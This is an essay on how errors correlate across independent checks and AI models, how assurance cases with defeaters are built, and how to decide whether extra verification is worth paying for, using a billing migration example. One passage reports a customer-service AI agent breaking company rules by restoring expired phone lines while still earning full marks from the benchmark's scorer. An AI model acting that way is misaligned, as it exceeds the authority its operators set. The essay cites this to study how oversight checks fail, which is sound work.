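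Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim. It works for any two checks. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of flawed work, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation between misses | Flawed work that passes both checks | Chance that the work is sound |
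|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 93% |
| 0.53 | 24% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 85% |

In every row the test misses 30% of all flawed work and the rehearsal misses 40%, so measuring each check separately can't show which row applies. To find that out, the company has to put the same planted errors through both checks and count how many pass both. In the bottom row the rehearsal catches nothing that the test missed, so after a passed test, a clean rehearsal gives the company no further evidence that the work is sound.

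### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and the majority decides the output. If the versions do fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

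Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. By Knight and Leveson's formula, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. One shared fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make the same mistakes there. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also warned that their result came from a single small program,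 and said that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They had 23 models write the program in three languages each, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial screening. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the agent didn't prevent the mistake.

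Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. Voting protected against the one bad program but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

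### Errors shared between AI models

AI models also share errors when they judge a claim instead of writing a program. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same true and false statements. Up to 37% of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false.

Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. As the formula shows, two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated, so a more accurate reviewer can help more than a more different one.

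*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. Using better models doesn't remove the problem of shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

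Combining different kinds of check is more promising. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applied several checks to 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. The benchmark's own scoring program failed 231 of them. Adding a program that checked whether the agent had followed the company's rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391. In 22 runs, the agent broke the rules by restoring a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, but still received full marks for the outcome.

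The two programs flagged 178 of the same runs, close to the 171 expected by chance. A third program, trained to predict failures from the benchmark's scores, agreed with the scoring program on 161 runs, compared with 93 expected by chance. Huang treats two sources that share labels as one source. These counts cover all the runs, so they don't show how often two checks miss the same flawed run. They do show that a new check that uses different information can find many new problems.

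The billing company should apply the same reasoning to its checks. A replay of old invoices, an engineer who reads the code and a clerk who remembers the promotion would probably miss different errors. Three agents that read the same specification could all miss the discount because the specification leaves it out.

### Writing the argument down

Likelihood ratios don't show whether the checks cover everything the company cares about. To address this, engineers write an *assurance case*, an argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended such cases partly because software developers rarely build the same thing twice, so evidence about one system rarely applies to another. It also recommended that reviewing a case cost no more than a tenth as much as building it.

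*Assurance 2.0* is a stricter version. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require the claims at each step to guarantee the claim above them, not just make it likely. Each step also needs a written justification, with any condition it depends on stated separately as a *side-claim*. Doubts go into the case as *defeaters*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its support.

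For the billing company, the main claim might be that on Monday the new system will send every customer a correct invoice, or the company will be able to return to the old one. Part of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record arrived unchanged | Comparison of every field | The comparison may misread dates in the same way as the import | A clerk checks 50 dates against paper invoices |
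| The amounts are right | Replay of last year's invoices | A discount may first apply next spring | Staff compare both systems with their clocks set to April |
| Customers will receive their invoices | A small batch of real invoices | The mail server may stop under full load | An engineer runs a load test |
| The old system can return in time | A timed restoration drill | The real restoration may take longer | The company accepts the doubt and allows four extra hours |

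The side-claim is that these four claims are enough. Someone could challenge it by pointing out that none of the four covers the reports the company sends to the tax office.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what somebody measured from what it means. For example, somebody may measure that a replay matched every invoice from last year, but they need a further argument to support the useful claim that the new system charges the right amounts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that anyone who dismisses a doubt record the reason and the assumptions behind it, so that a reviewer can reopen the question if an assumption turns out to be wrong.

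The case is ready when its writers have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. This standard requires an almost complete understanding of how the system works, and nobody has that for an agent. The standard is more realistic for a frozen migration program and its converted data, so the company should base its case mainly on those and make as few claims as possible about the agent.

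*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes how a case changes when agents remain part of the system. Traditional cases assume that the system and its evidence stay fairly stable and that people manage any changes. A case for an agent also has to record what authority people have given it, which evidence an AI produced, and which events would invalidate the argument. For example, if the provider updates the agent's model on Thursday, Wednesday's rehearsal no longer supports any claim about how the agent will behave on Friday.

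Huang proposes a ledger that lists every requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. In the telephone company's runs, the ban on restoring expired lines was not established, because the agent broke it 30 times. Huang showed that a gate in front of the agent's tools would have rejected all 30 commands. For a system with that gate, the ban counts as established, as long as every command passes through the gate. In 49 of the runs, no check flagged anything, but Huang doesn't count those runs as evidence that the agent complied, since each check looks only for its own kind of failure.

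### One number or a list of doubts

Researchers disagree about whether to combine the evidence into a single probability. Bishop and colleagues are in favor, and point to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence showed fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands on its protection software, so the regulators settled for one in 1,000. Nobody could say how confident the assessors were in that figure, or how confident they needed to be. Expressing confidence in words can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways.

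Sion and April, whose Verification Contract lists the evidence to collect before release, leave a total score out of their final report because, they argue, nobody yet has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. Graydon and Holloway, whose critique Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, examined a dozen methods of calculating confidence and found implausible results. With one method, reducing confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% would lower the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

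Another difficulty is that the right calculation depends on the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. All seven parts of the argument had to hold, so to be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about the future.

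Multiplying confidence like this makes sense when every part must succeed, but not when two separate checks support the same claim, because the second check should raise confidence and multiplying would lower it. For independent checks, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead. If testing leaves 5% doubt and an analysis of the code leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

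They then multiply this by their confidence that the two checks are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This is because the calculation assumes the checks provide no assurance when they overlap. If overlapping checks were still worth as much as the better of the two, the result would be about 99%, so the choice of assumption changes the result by almost ten percentage points.

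The list is better for deciding what to fix, and no average should hide a missing backup. But the company must eventually decide whether to migrate, and if it goes ahead, it is treating the chance of success as high enough. It is better to state that chance so others can challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly calculate a number only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the doubts.

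The company can also allow for doubt about its own calculation. Suppose it is 80% sure that the assumptions behind its 87% estimate are right, and would otherwise use its original estimate of 60%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 82%.

### When to go ahead

How high the chance must be depends on what the company could gain or lose. Let p be the probability that the work is sound, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't, both compared with keeping the old system. The company should go ahead when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

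pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(G + L)

Suppose a sound migration is worth $200,000. In the reversible version, the company notices any fault on Monday morning and restores the old system at a cost of $100,000. In the irreversible version, a fault sends wrong invoices to customers, the old system is gone, and the company loses $2 million.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable chance of success | 33% | 91% |
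| Expected result at 93% | +$179,000 | +$46,000 |
| Expected result at 87% | +$161,000 | −$86,000 |

The company could have gone ahead with the reversible version on the original 60%. The decision on the irreversible version depends on whether the rehearsal catches different faults from the acceptance test, and on the starting figure. If the company had started from 83%, the adjusted rate for its own past projects, even the overlapping checks would have raised the figure to 96%.

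The company should separately estimate the loss from faults that it would discover too late to go back, such as a discount missing from next April's invoices.

The rule also treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained. If losing $2 million would close the company, L should be larger than $2 million.

### When another check is worth its price

Suppose the company is considering the irreversible version at 87%. Without more evidence, it should keep the old system, which has an expected result of zero. An outside engineer offers to review the migration. The engineer would approve 95% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, and would look for different faults from those the earlier checks looked for.

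The chance of approving sound work is 0.87 × 0.95, or 82.65%, and the chance of approving flawed work is 0.13 × 0.20, or 2.6%. If the company migrates only after an approval, its expected result is

0.8265 × $200,000 − 0.026 × $2,000,000 = $113,300

The review is therefore worth up to $113,300. Approval would raise the chance of success to 97%, and rejection would lower it to about 29%.

In the reversible version, the same review is worth only $1,700. Without the review, the company would go ahead with an expected result of $161,000, and the review raises this to $162,700. If the review costs $20,000, the company should buy it for the irreversible migration but not for the reversible one.

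A third option is another rehearsal of the same kind, which might pass 95% of sound work and 90% of the flawed work that has survived so far. A pass would raise the chance of success only from 87% to 88%, still below the 91% that the irreversible version requires, and a failure would lower it. The company would keep the old system either way, so the rehearsal has no value for this decision.

The company can also calculate the most a check could be worth without knowing how good the check is. A perfect check would let it migrate only when the work is sound. For the irreversible version, such a check would be worth 0.87 × $200,000, or $174,000. For the reversible version, it would save only the expected loss of 0.13 × $100,000, or $13,000.

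Reducing the possible loss is sometimes cheaper than learning more. For example, holding Monday's invoices in a queue for a two-hour inspection might cut the loss from $2 million to $500,000. The lowest acceptable chance of success would then fall from 91% to 71%. With an 87% chance of success, the expected gain would be $109,000, almost as much as with the outside review, and the inspection would take two hours of staff time.
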